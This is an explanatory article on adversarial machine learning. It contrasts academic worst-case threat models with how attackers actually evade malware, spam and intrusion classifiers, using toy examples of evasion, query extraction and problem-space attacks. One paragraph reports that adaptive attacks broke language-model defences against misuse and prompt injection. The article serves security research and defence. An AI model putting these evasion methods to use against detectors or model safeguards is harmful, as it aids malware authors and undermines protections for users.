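# Academic threat models and real attacker behaviour in machine-learning security

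## What is a threat model, and how did this dispute begin?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. Its best-known subject is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input that a trained classifier would reject, such as a virus or a spam email, until the classifier accepts it. Many of the field's thousands of papers assume an attacker who knows the classifier in full and calculates the best alteration. People who run malware and spam filters for a living tend to reply that the criminals they meet don't work this way. Much of the disagreement concerns threat models. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can do and will try, and a claim that a classifier is "secure" or "broken" means little without one.

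### One file and one classifier

Take a Windows program that steals passwords, and a classifier that has to block it or let it through. The classifier does not work on the program itself. Other software first extracts a list of numbers from the file, its features, and the model computes on those. Suppose, in a toy version, that there are only three. Feature $x_1$ is 1 if the program calls a function for writing into another program's memory, $x_2$ is 1 if the file contains a block of data that looks encrypted, and $x_3$ counts text strings that are common in commercial software. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

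$$\text{score} = 2.0\,x_1 + 1.5\,x_2 - 0.5\,x_3$$

The classifier blocks every file that scores above a threshold, here 2. The password stealer has the memory call and the encrypted block but none of the strings, so it scores 3.5 and the classifier blocks it. A weighted sum with a threshold is a linear classifier. Many spam filters of the early 2000s had this form, as Lowd and Meek noted in *Adversarial Learning* (2005).

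The program's author can get it through with an evasion attack, in this case by adding strings of text to the file. The strings do nothing when the program runs, but each one takes half a point off the score. Three of them bring the score down to 2, and the file passes.

One way an attacker can discover that adding strings lowers the score is to use the gradient, the list of slopes that measure how fast the score changes as each feature increases. For a linear classifier, the gradient is just the list of weights, (2.0, 1.5, −0.5), and is the same for every file. In a neural network, the slopes differ from point to point, so a gradient-based attack takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The gradient alone doesn't show which features the attacker can change without breaking the malware. In the toy example, the memory call has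 the steepest slope, and removing it would lower the score by two points, but the program would probably no longer be able to steal passwords.

An attacker who cannot see a classifier's weights can still send queries, submitting inputs and learning from the verdicts. Lowd and Meek studied how much an attacker can learn this way. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts, then changes the blocked input's features one at a time to match the accepted one until the verdict flips, which gives a point close to the boundary. From there, the attacker moves each feature in turn and measures how far it has to go before the verdict flips again; a shorter distance means a larger weight. If the features are continuous, this recovers all the weights, up to a common factor and to any chosen precision, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially. The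 task is much harder with yes-or-no features.

A transfer attack needs fewer queries, or none. The attacker collects similar files, trains a substitute model on them, uses the substitute's gradient to modify a file, and tries that file on the real classifier.

### The four parts of a threat model

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Most later work follows this scheme.

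The password stealer's developer wants one harmful file to get through while the detector otherwise works as usual (an integrity violation). Other attackers might want to make a filter useless to its legitimate users (an availability violation) or to extract private information about the model or the people in its training data. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights, and an attacker may know any of these without the others. Capabilities include whether the attacker can tamper with the training data (called poisoning) or only with the inputs to a finished model, and what limits apply to those changes. Altered malware, for example, must still work.

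The scheme's academic origin is clearest in its definition of strategy. Biggio and Roli define strategy as the solution to an optimisation problem, meaning the change that best serves the attacker's goal, given what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker can make. The goal, knowledge and capabilities therefore determine the strategy. A practitioner who says that attackers don't behave like that may accept the goal and the capabilities and object only to the claim about what attackers will try.

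Researchers usually use colours to label how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can learn about it only from its outputs. The typical grey-box attacker knows the features and the type of algorithm but has neither the training data nor the weights, and so trains a substitute model. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker is never completely ignorant. Padding a program with code that never executes will not help it evade a detector that analyses programs as they run, so the attacker needs some idea of what kind of features the detector uses.

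Researchers define "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared the definitions in papers from leading security conferences. One team used "white-box" for an attacker who has the model and its parameters but no training data, while others called the same attacker "grey-box". One "black-box" attacker had no substitute data, while another already had trained models for the same task. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend replacing these labels with "perfect", "limited" or "zero" knowledge, stated separately for each component.

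### The evasion problem as a formula

The standard academic problem is to find a small change to an input that flips the model's answer:

$$\text{find } \delta \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad M(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad \text{where } M(x) = y$$

Here $x$ is the original input as a list of numbers (the three features of the file, or the pixel values of an image), $M$ is the model, and $y$ is the correct label, which the model gives to $x$ before the attack. The change, $\delta$, is a list of the same length, and $x+\delta$ is the altered input, or "adversarial example". The bars $\|\cdot\|$ stand for a measure of size, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the largest size that the attacker may use. Another condition is not written in the formula but still applies, which is that $y$ must remain the true label of $x+\delta$. For example, altering a virus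 so that it is no longer a virus does not count as evasion.

Size can be measured in several ways. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, $\ell_2$ is straight-line distance, and $\ell_1$ is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. In the toy example, if size is measured with $\ell_1$ and only the strings can change, the problem has no solution at $\varepsilon = 2$ but has one at $\varepsilon = 3$.

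Biggio and Roli prefer a version in which the attacker aims for the greatest possible margin:

$$\max_{x'} \; \Big[ \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x') \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x') \le d_{\max}, \quad x_{\text{lb}} \le x' \le x_{\text{ub}}$$

The altered input is now $x'$. The model gives it a score $f_k(x')$ for the true class $k$ and a score $f_l(x')$ for each other class $l$. The attacker tries to make the highest of these other scores exceed the true class's score by as much as possible. The bound $d_{\max}$ on the distance $d$ serves the same purpose as $\varepsilon$. The terms $x_{\text{lb}}$ and $x_{\text{ub}}$ are lower and upper limits for each feature, and they express some of the practical constraints. For example, if an attacker can add code to a file but can't safely remove any, the lower limit is the feature's original value.

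The reason for the change is that a real attacker need not stop at the smallest alteration that works. Three strings are just enough to get the password stealer through, but ten would bring its score to −1.5 with hardly more effort. Minimal changes measure a model's sensitivity rather than its security. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring security by repeating the attack with larger and larger bounds and plotting how the model's accuracy falls.

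Work on images usually sets $\varepsilon$ small enough that a person will not notice the change. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so the bound can be far looser for malware, provided that a working file with the altered features exists. This condition is important because the formula changes numbers in feature space, while the attacker has to produce actual files, web pages or network traffic in problem space.

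### The model and the system around it

The $M$ in the formula is also only one component of what an attacker faces. Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish the model from the ML system, which is the whole pipeline that prepares the input, applies one or more models, and uses the result. The pipeline may include rules and human analysts. Some inputs never reach a model. For example, a network intrusion detector can send traffic that matches a known attack signature to a separate branch that uses no machine learning. An attacker who has every weight of the model but does not know how the input is preprocessed therefore has perfect knowledge of the model and limited knowledge of the system.

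They classify systems by how much outsiders can see. An open system has public source code, and their examples are the driving software OpenPilot and the language model GPT-2. A closed system is proprietary. Its users can supply inputs and observe outputs but cannot inspect the system's inner workings, and the owner may restrict use with a fee or a query limit. Among closed systems, Google Translate is free to use and the image-recognition service Clarifai is restricted.

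An invisible system gives outsiders less than that. Its administrators control it, and for them it may be open or closed, but the ordinary users whose behaviour it monitors may not know that it has produced an output. If an output does affect them, they may not learn when or why, because the effect can arrive late and mixed with the effects of other systems. In *Security of Machine Learning*, their report on a 2022 seminar, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues include an example from Pavel Laskov of the University of Liechtenstein. He and his co-authors modelled an attacker on a 5G mobile network who can make their own phones behave in any way they like but cannot see the predictions of the network's models. The attacker sees only a change in the signals the phones receive, so they cannot use query attacks in the style of Lowd and Meek, which need a verdict for every input.

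### From spam filters to Dagstuhl

Researchers have doubted the all-knowing attacker almost since the field began. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) started from two tricks that spammers already used, inserting innocent words into their emails and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. They modelled this as a game between a classifier and an adversary who looks for the lowest-penalty set of changes that turns "spam" into "not spam". To make the game solvable, they let each player know all the other's parameters. They conceded that this was unlikely in practice, though each side could perhaps guess the other's parameters roughly. A year later, Lowd and Meek called the assumption unrealistic. Their query attack, which assigns a penalty to each change the spammer makes, was meant to replace it.

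Gradient-based attacks entered machine-learning security through work on malware. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Laskov published a detector for malicious PDF files. They reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear version of the detector, and they attributed this to the nonlinearity. Biggio and his co-workers suspected that the attack was just better suited to linear classifiers, so they attacked nonlinear ones by following their gradients. This worked, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

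The surge had another source, research into what deep networks learn from images. Around 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest changes that would make a network misclassify a picture. They expected the changes to be visible, but found ones that people could hardly see. By 2017 Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on the subject from the previous two years. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues collected from the four main security conferences of 2019 to 2021, 63% still used images in their experiments, while 5% used malware, phishing or network intrusion. Some researchers also had misgivings, including Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who in 2018 tried to relate adversarial examples to real-world conditions.

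In July 2022 researchers and people from industry met for a week at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars. One question on the programme was which attacks are likely in practice. Kathrin Grosse of the University of Cagliari opened with a survey of practitioners titled "Why do so?", which was roughly how they had responded to the idea of defending models against such attacks. According to the slides for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), some of the industry attendees kept saying during the week that "Real attackers guess". Biggio and colleagues report that one working group blamed practitioners' indifference on research that relies on simplistic assumptions and old image benchmarks.

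The argument went public a week later, when Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, posted a diagram on Twitter comparing the single classifier of the research papers with the pipeline of a real malware detector. He explained why adversarial examples were not a first priority for his team. Biggio and Konstantin Berlin, the head of Saxe's team, both replied. Apruzzese and colleagues, who reprint the exchange, think the two sides were assuming different threat models. Berlin had in mind attacks launched at scale, whereas the attackers in research papers tend to be subtle.

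The position paper grew out of that month. Its six authors came from two universities and from Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, and most of them had been at Dagstuhl. They posted it in December 2022, with three case studies from industry, and presented it in February 2023 at the first IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The title is in quotation marks, and a slide near the end of the talk gives "We cannot prove it (yet)" as the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

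### The two positions

The researchers argue that a security test should assume the strongest attacker, and that designers should find weaknesses before attackers do and not count on the model staying secret. According to Biggio and Roli, a classifier that withstands an attack not designed for it may still fail against a more powerful one, and two classifiers are comparable only if both face the same worst case. On Twitter, Biggio conceded that the usual norms are not much use for malware and that he and his colleagues had never set out to defeat a complete antivirus product. He still thought that an automated search over more realistic changes could expose blind spots in complex systems, that the work makes attacks harder, and that people should know when a model has not learned what they think it has.

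The practitioners' case starts from a limited budget. Berlin pointed out that plenty of simpler attacks already get past detectors, and he questioned why adversarial examples should take priority. Cybercrime is a business, and in his view the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no identifiable feature in common, rather than computing the adversarial example. He was willing to bet that if someone deployed most of the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours, and the attacker would have to rewrite the program that generates the files. Attackers who work by trial and error do not need the model's weights, which they could not obtain for most deployed systems anyway.

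## Why do researchers assume an attacker who knows everything?

Researchers give several reasons for testing against an all-knowing attacker. Defenders can't count on keeping a design secret, and secrets tend to leak over time. Defences that have faced only weak attacks usually fail against better ones. And a model that withstands the strongest attacker should withstand every weaker one, so one hard test can replace many easier ones. The argument depends mostly on this last claim, which is true only under a condition that malware authors have no reason to respect.

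### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key has to stay secret, and the army can change it. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, and they call relying on a secret design "security through obscurity".

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that no defender can reasonably expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even if attackers never see the model itself. The defender may still keep a key-like secret, provided it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't extract it with queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting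 the expected output from the observed one.

A trained model's weights make a poor key because they are hard to keep secret and hard to replace effectively. Lowd and Meek's queries can extract the weights of a linear classifier, and the longer a detector is in use, the more verdicts outsiders can collect. If the weights leak, the defender can retrain, but a model trained on similar data will probably share many of the old one's mistakes (transfer attacks depend on this). The principle is only that a defender shouldn't rely on the weights staying secret. How often attackers have them is an empirical question.

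### Defences that failed when someone tried harder

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies how a defence works and designs an attack specifically for it. Carlini and David Wagner did this in 2017 for ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and evaded all ten, according to the short history in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

The best-known case came a year later, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The defences came from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, and their papers all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the model's slopes useless to an attacker without making the model much harder to fool.

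Suppose the classifier in the password-stealer example rounded every feature to a whole number before adding them up. The score would then change in jumps, and the slope between jumps would be zero. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. A gradient-based attack would have no direction to follow, but a file with three extra strings would still pass. Some defences alter each input at random, so the gradient differs every time (a stochastic gradient). Others run the input through a network many times, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large (a vanishing or exploding gradient).

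They found a way around each. If a preprocessing step $g$ returns something close to its input, the attacker can leave $g$ in place when computing the score and ignore it when computing the slope:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\hat{x}$ is the current version of the input. Each step is slightly off, but the errors matter little over many steps. The researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws to attack randomised defences. For the repeated networks, they rewrote the problem in variables whose gradients behaved normally.

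The attacks changed images only within the limits each defence had set. Four of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients fell to 0% accuracy, two to 5% and 9%, and one to 55%. The two defences without obfuscated gradients used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers. Their accuracy fell to 47% and 15%, so even the better one misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Three of the other seven teams had also proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but the figures here are for the method alone.

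A defence that only obscures a model's gradients stops attackers who use those gradients, and practitioners doubt that such attackers exist. The warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list for these defences include random guessing that finds errors where a gradient-based attack finds none, and black-box attacks that do better than white-box ones. An attacker who only guesses could therefore fool a model that had passed a gradient-based test.

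Researchers accepted the lesson, at least formally. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defence papers with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using attacks that were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques. The defences' inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues think nobody can automate adaptive testing.

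The same thing has since happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences against misuse and hidden instructions, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. A practitioner with a limited budget may find the difficulty more useful to know. But companies use adaptive tests too. Google's Gemini developers tested their own defences this way, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives Kerckhoffs's reason, which is to avoid security through obscurity.

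### What a worst-case result proves

The inference from the strongest attacker to all the others is a short piece of mathematics. Let $S(x)$ be the set of altered inputs that a test allows, let $L$ measure how wrong the model's answer is, and let $a(x)$ be the input that some real attacker submits. Then

$$L\big(M(a(x)),\,y\big) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(M(x'),\,y\big) \quad \text{if } a(x) \in S(x)$$

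The worst case over $S(x)$, the set of inputs an attacker can submit in place of $x$, doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. An attacker who guesses and one who follows gradients both submit one member of $S(x)$, and neither can do more damage than its worst member. Robustness to white-box attackers therefore implies robustness to black-box ones, but the reverse doesn't follow.

Testers rarely know the true worst case. They know the worst input that their attacks have found, and a better attack may find a worse one, so accuracy under attack tends to look higher than it is. No single attack is best in every setting. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues chose the white-box setting because it represents the worst case, then took well-known attacks apart and recombined the pieces into 576 variants. Which variant did best depended heavily on the data, the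 model and the threat model.

A certified defence avoids this problem by proving a bound on the maximum, but the proof covers only inputs in $S(x)$. The password stealer scores 3.5 against a threshold of 2. If $S(x)$ allows up to two extra strings and no other change, the lowest possible score is 2.5, and the classifier will block the file whatever the attacker knows. Suppose its author then rewrites the program to steal passwords without writing into another program's memory. This change is outside $S(x)$, so the proof is still correct even though the first feature becomes 0, the score falls to 1.5, and the file passes without any added strings.

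Real certificates have the same gap. *RS-Del* (2023) describes a malware detector with a median certified radius of 137 bytes, so for half of the test files, no edits of up to 137 bytes can change the verdict. The guarantee lowered accuracy by only two or three percentage points. With a threshold that favours catching malware, the median rose to as much as 582 bytes for malicious files. But a program can easily run to hundreds of thousands of bytes, and packing it (compressing or encrypting it until it runs) changes most of them.

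Robustness to one kind of change is also a poor guide to robustness to other kinds. *Auto-ART* (2026) reviews a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested sixteen models against nine types of attack at twenty strengths each. The models did worse than random guessing against whichever attack was most effective on them, even where average robustness had improved.

### The charge that researchers play abstract games

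In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) considered which changes belong in $S(x)$. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each type.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can notice | None found |
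| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person | An innocent-sounding advertisement that triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam and malware |
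| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Researchers also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker's method doesn't depend on the current model, a defender who has seen some examples of the attack can train on them, which is a large advantage. Most papers remove this advantage by requiring the defender to anticipate every attack.

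Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that used roughly the rules of the standard evasion problem, with a randomly chosen input as the starting point. They could not find a real system whose attackers would have to follow those rules. The favourite example in these papers was a stop sign with subtle alterations that fool a self-driving car, but a vandal can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues also found it implausible that malware authors would start from a randomly chosen malicious file, or would keep their changes small as measured in the defender's features.

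They also point to the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for handwritten digits by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken under its own rule that no pixel may change by more than 0.3. Gilmer's team ignored the rule and changed only background pixels, leaving the digits readable, and accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line at a random angle across the picture, which required no knowledge of the model and needed a median of six queries to produce an error. The dataset is only a toy one, but the line attack is close to what practitioners say attackers do, and the best available defence against worst-case attacks on that dataset did little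 to stop it.

One member of the team, Ian Goodfellow, had helped start the research on small changes and disagreed with part of the paper. He thought the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He would choose a model by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison, a hardened model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That estimate comes from an attack of only ten steps, so the true break-even point is probably higher. He also defended work on small changes as basic research that may help security later.

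Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, gave a fuller reply the next year. They accept that limits on the size of a change poorly match real threats, but argue that exact rules make claims testable and that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. The second argument is convincing for photographs, because an attacker who can change a picture freely can also change it slightly. It is weaker for malware, where a small change in the features may not correspond to any working file.

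They also give two reasons unrelated to criminals. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion, while a deliberate search may find it. A model that outperforms people on ordinary pictures but fails on slightly altered ones evidently doesn't see as people do. These are good reasons to study how models fail, but they don't make accuracy at a given $\varepsilon$ a measure of security. Gilmer and colleagues note that the best solutions to the small-change problem hadn't carried over to other threat models.

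Carlini has pushed for more realistic targets. On a slide about malware in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, he describes an attacker who has almost no query access and doesn't know the features or the model, and he adds that the usual limits on how much an input can change don't matter. He cares less about whether a defence is robust than about learning something new from it.

### When the attacker knows less

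The worst-case bound covers attackers with any amount of knowledge, but it doesn't show how much less an attacker who knows little could achieve. Ling Huang and co-authors, whom Gilmer and colleagues quote, warned that assuming an all-knowing adversary can be too pessimistic and wanted researchers to quantify the effect of attackers' knowledge.

*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tried to study transfer attacks with a more realistic attacker. Earlier studies had usually let the attacker train the substitute model on the victim's own training data, which few companies publish. In this study, the attacker has to collect and label separate data, can't query the victim, and gets only one attempt, but does know the victim's architecture. The team divided four image datasets between a victim and a substitute, varying how many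 classes the two had in common and how much data they shared within those classes. They computed attacks on the substitute with up to 1,000 gradient steps, applied them to the victim, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Training and attacking the models took months of the team's computing capacity.

One would expect attacks to work better as the overlap grows. The table gives the correlation between overlap and success. A correlation of 1 means they rise together in a straight line, and a negative value means success tends to fall as overlap grows.

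| Dataset | Shared classes | Shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |

Only the results on Fashion-MNIST and Mini-ImageNet are as expected, and even those on Mini-ImageNet have odd peaks. The attack lowered the victim's accuracy by 35 points when half of the classes and three quarters of the data were shared, more than at any neighbouring setting. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results also varied more from run to run when the overlap was small. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the reversed signs.

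Surprisingly, when the victim and the attacker's substitute model had few classes in common, adversarial training on Mini-ImageNet left the victim up to 5.9 points less accurate under attack than ordinary training did. The team suggests that the victim had overfitted to attacks on its own classes. But they had also adversarially trained the substitute, so part of the loss may come from better attacks. They also designed an attack that ignores a random selection of the substitute's classes at each step. This removed most of the variation in success rate due to class overlap and lets an attacker estimate a minimum success rate in advance.

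Studies of malware detectors suggest that attacks can succeed far less often when the attacker doesn't know the target model. *Android HIV* (2018) reports attacks that were built against a substitute for Drebin, a detector of Android malware, and then tried on Drebin itself. When the attack could alter only 104 features that record an app's permissions, it evaded the substitute 91% of the time and Drebin 9% of the time. With a different set of features, the rates were 97.7% and 74%. Attacks also transferred poorly between the three malware detectors in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024), largely because each detector used different features.

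An attacker who can't query the victim's model may not notice that an attack works less well on it than on their own substitute. In the image experiments of *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), attackers with limited knowledge of the features had high success rates on their substitutes but very low ones on the victim's model. In another setting, where attackers had only part of the training data, success on the victim's model fell to 19%. An attacker with a single chance, as in Richards's threat model, has to plan for the worst likely results. A criminal who can send out a thousand variants and see which ones get through can tolerate a low success rate.

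## Do attacks computed on features survive in real files and traffic?

A criminal who sends out a thousand malware variants needs each one to be a working program, but a gradient-based attack produces only lists of features. For malware and network traffic, turning those features back into real files or traffic is often the hardest part. This step is trivial for photographs because the pixel values are both the file and the model's input.

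One reason is that feature extraction discards most of the file. In the toy classifier, $x_3 = 3$ means that a program contains three common strings, but not which ones or where. Many files share the same list of features, and some lists match no file. Extraction software also counts, rounds and looks things up, so an attacker has no gradient to follow from the features back to the bytes. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

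### Three features that can't move separately

Features also depend on one another. Suppose the password stealer sends what it has collected to its owner, and an intrusion detector watches the network. The detector uses the number of packets $n$, the duration $D$ in seconds, and the average gap $g$ between packets:

$$\text{score} = 0.2\,n - 0.1\,D + 1.0\,g, \qquad \text{where } D = (n-1)\,g$$

The detector raises an alarm when the score is above 2. The program needs at least 11 packets and sends them one second apart, so the transfer takes 10 seconds and scores 2.2. The gradient is 0.2 for packet count, −0.1 for duration and 1.0 for the gap between packets, so a longer duration and shorter gaps would lower the score. An attack that treats the features as independent might choose 12 seconds and gaps of 0.8 seconds, for a score of 1.8. But 11 packets with gaps of 0.8 seconds take 8 seconds,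 so the attacker has to change the packet count, the duration or the gap.

| Traffic | $n$ | $D$ | $g$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Computed from the gradient (impossible) | 11 | 12 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Same packets and gap, different duration | 11 | 8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same packets and duration, different gap | 11 | 12 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Same duration and gap, more packets | 16 | 12 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
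| An evasion that works | 12 | 55 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

None of the three repairs gets the traffic through, and one makes it more suspicious. Substituting the link between the features into the score gives $0.2n + (1.1 - 0.1n)g$. With 11 packets, the gap has no effect on the score. With 12 or more, longer gaps lower it. The traffic in the last row therefore passes, even though its packet count and gap both moved opposite to the direction given by the gradient. An attacker who tried different sending speeds and could see the verdicts might find traffic that passes without any calculation.

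Real traffic has many such links. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) give almost the same example in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*: an attacker can't lengthen a connection while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Attackers also can't set every feature freely, because the number of bytes a server sends back depends on the server, and the protocol number has to be one that exists. If an attacker changes a length field in a packet's header so that it no longer matches the packet, the receiving computer discards the packet.

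### What a working attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for an attack in problem space. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically, which for software often means adding code without removing any (available transformations). The altered program must still do its job (preserved semantics). No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice the program has to pass a set of tests. The file must also look genuine to a person inspecting it (plausibility), and checking this may require human judges. Finally, the change must survive any cleaning the defender does before the model runs, such as deleting unused code (robustness to preprocessing). The extra strings in the password stealer easily meet the first two conditions but might fail the fourth, because a defender could strip out text that the program never uses.

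Meeting these conditions usually changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. To add one function call, for example, the attacker may also have to add its parameters and the library it comes from. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as $\eta$:

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

Here $z$ is the original file, $T$ is the modification, and $\varphi$ is the step that turns a file into features. The original features are $x$, and $\delta^*$ is the change the attacker computed. In the traffic example, $\delta^*$ was (0, +2, −0.2). Keeping the new duration and gap required five more packets, so the side effect $\eta$ was (5, 0, 0) and the score went up. Side effects can also lower a score. The attacker generally can't calculate them in advance, and the same piece of code may have different side effects in different programs.

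They also prove that a working evasion can exist only if some allowed change to the features evades the model, and that such a change is enough if the attacker can set the features to any allowed values. Programs don't meet this second condition, but images nearly do, since an attacker can edit every pixel separately.

A feature-space test therefore cannot show that a real attack exists. It can rule out real attacks, but only if the changes it allows include every change that real modifications can make to the features. In the traffic example, a test that allowed each feature to change by at most 2 would find the attack that is impossible in real traffic and miss the one that works.

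### Android malware that still runs

Pierazzi and colleagues also built an attack to meet all four conditions. It copies code from harmless apps into malicious ones, where the added code never runs. They tested it on Drebin, a linear classifier, and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Their dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The attacker knew everything about the model, and the test used only malware that the detector had caught.

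Every app that the attack produced got past both detectors, but the software that inserts the code often crashed. Counting crashes as failures, the attack succeeded for 89.5% of apps in the easiest setting and 73.3% in the hardest. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the crashes to bugs in a research tool, which a determined criminal could presumably fix. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. The researchers confirmed that the altered apps install and start on a simulated phone, but didn't test them against commercial antivirus products.

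The hardened model forced the attacker to change more features. But the size and other statistics of the altered apps stayed mostly within the normal range for harmless apps, and differed little from those of apps altered to evade the ordinary model. The number of altered features therefore overstated the strength of the defence.

Earlier attacks on Android detectors had often failed one of the conditions. Grosse and colleagues changed apps only by adding entries to the list of permissions and components that each app declares, and a defender could detect and remove unused entries. A method by Yang and colleagues broke most of the apps it changed. Feature-space tests can therefore count attacks that nobody could carry out, and they can also overrate a defence that real files get past.

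### Does training on unrealistic attacks help?

Producing realistic attacks takes minutes per file, whereas feature-space attacks can be generated in bulk. Defenders would save a lot of work if adversarial training on feature-space attacks also protected against realistic ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared the two for text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. It concludes that feature-space attacks can harden a model against realistic ones, but only under specific conditions, so a defender can't assume the same protection in a new domain.

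*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) found no such protection on Windows malware. It studied a detector that its developers update every month with a few newly labelled files. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, was applied directly to the features. A second attack, MalGuise, modifies the program itself while keeping it functional, and uses only the detector's scores. Without a defence, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise 13% of the time.

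The difficulty of building working programs can't explain the whole difference, because the PGD attacker also knew the model's gradients. Training on PGD attacks reduced their success to as little as 3.2% but gave no protection against MalGuise. Training on MalGuise reduced its success to 5.1% but left the detector fully vulnerable to PGD. A company that had tested only with PGD would have fixed the weakness to PGD, which had succeeded 100% of the time, but not the weakness to MalGuise, which had succeeded 13% of the time using actual files.

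Li and colleagues strengthened the training on MalGuise attacks by also adding altered versions of the older training files. MalGuise's success rate fell to 3.2%, but accuracy on malware fell by 32–44%, and the training overhead was 76.8-fold.

### Network attackers who never see a verdict

Intrusion detectors are even harder to attack by the textbook method, because they are usually hidden and only administrators see their verdicts. An outsider also can't reach the feature vector inside the pipeline or easily find out which features the detector uses. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that some papers get around this by assuming the attacker has already broken into the detector. They ask why an attacker with that much access would compute gradients instead of just trying things and watching the result.

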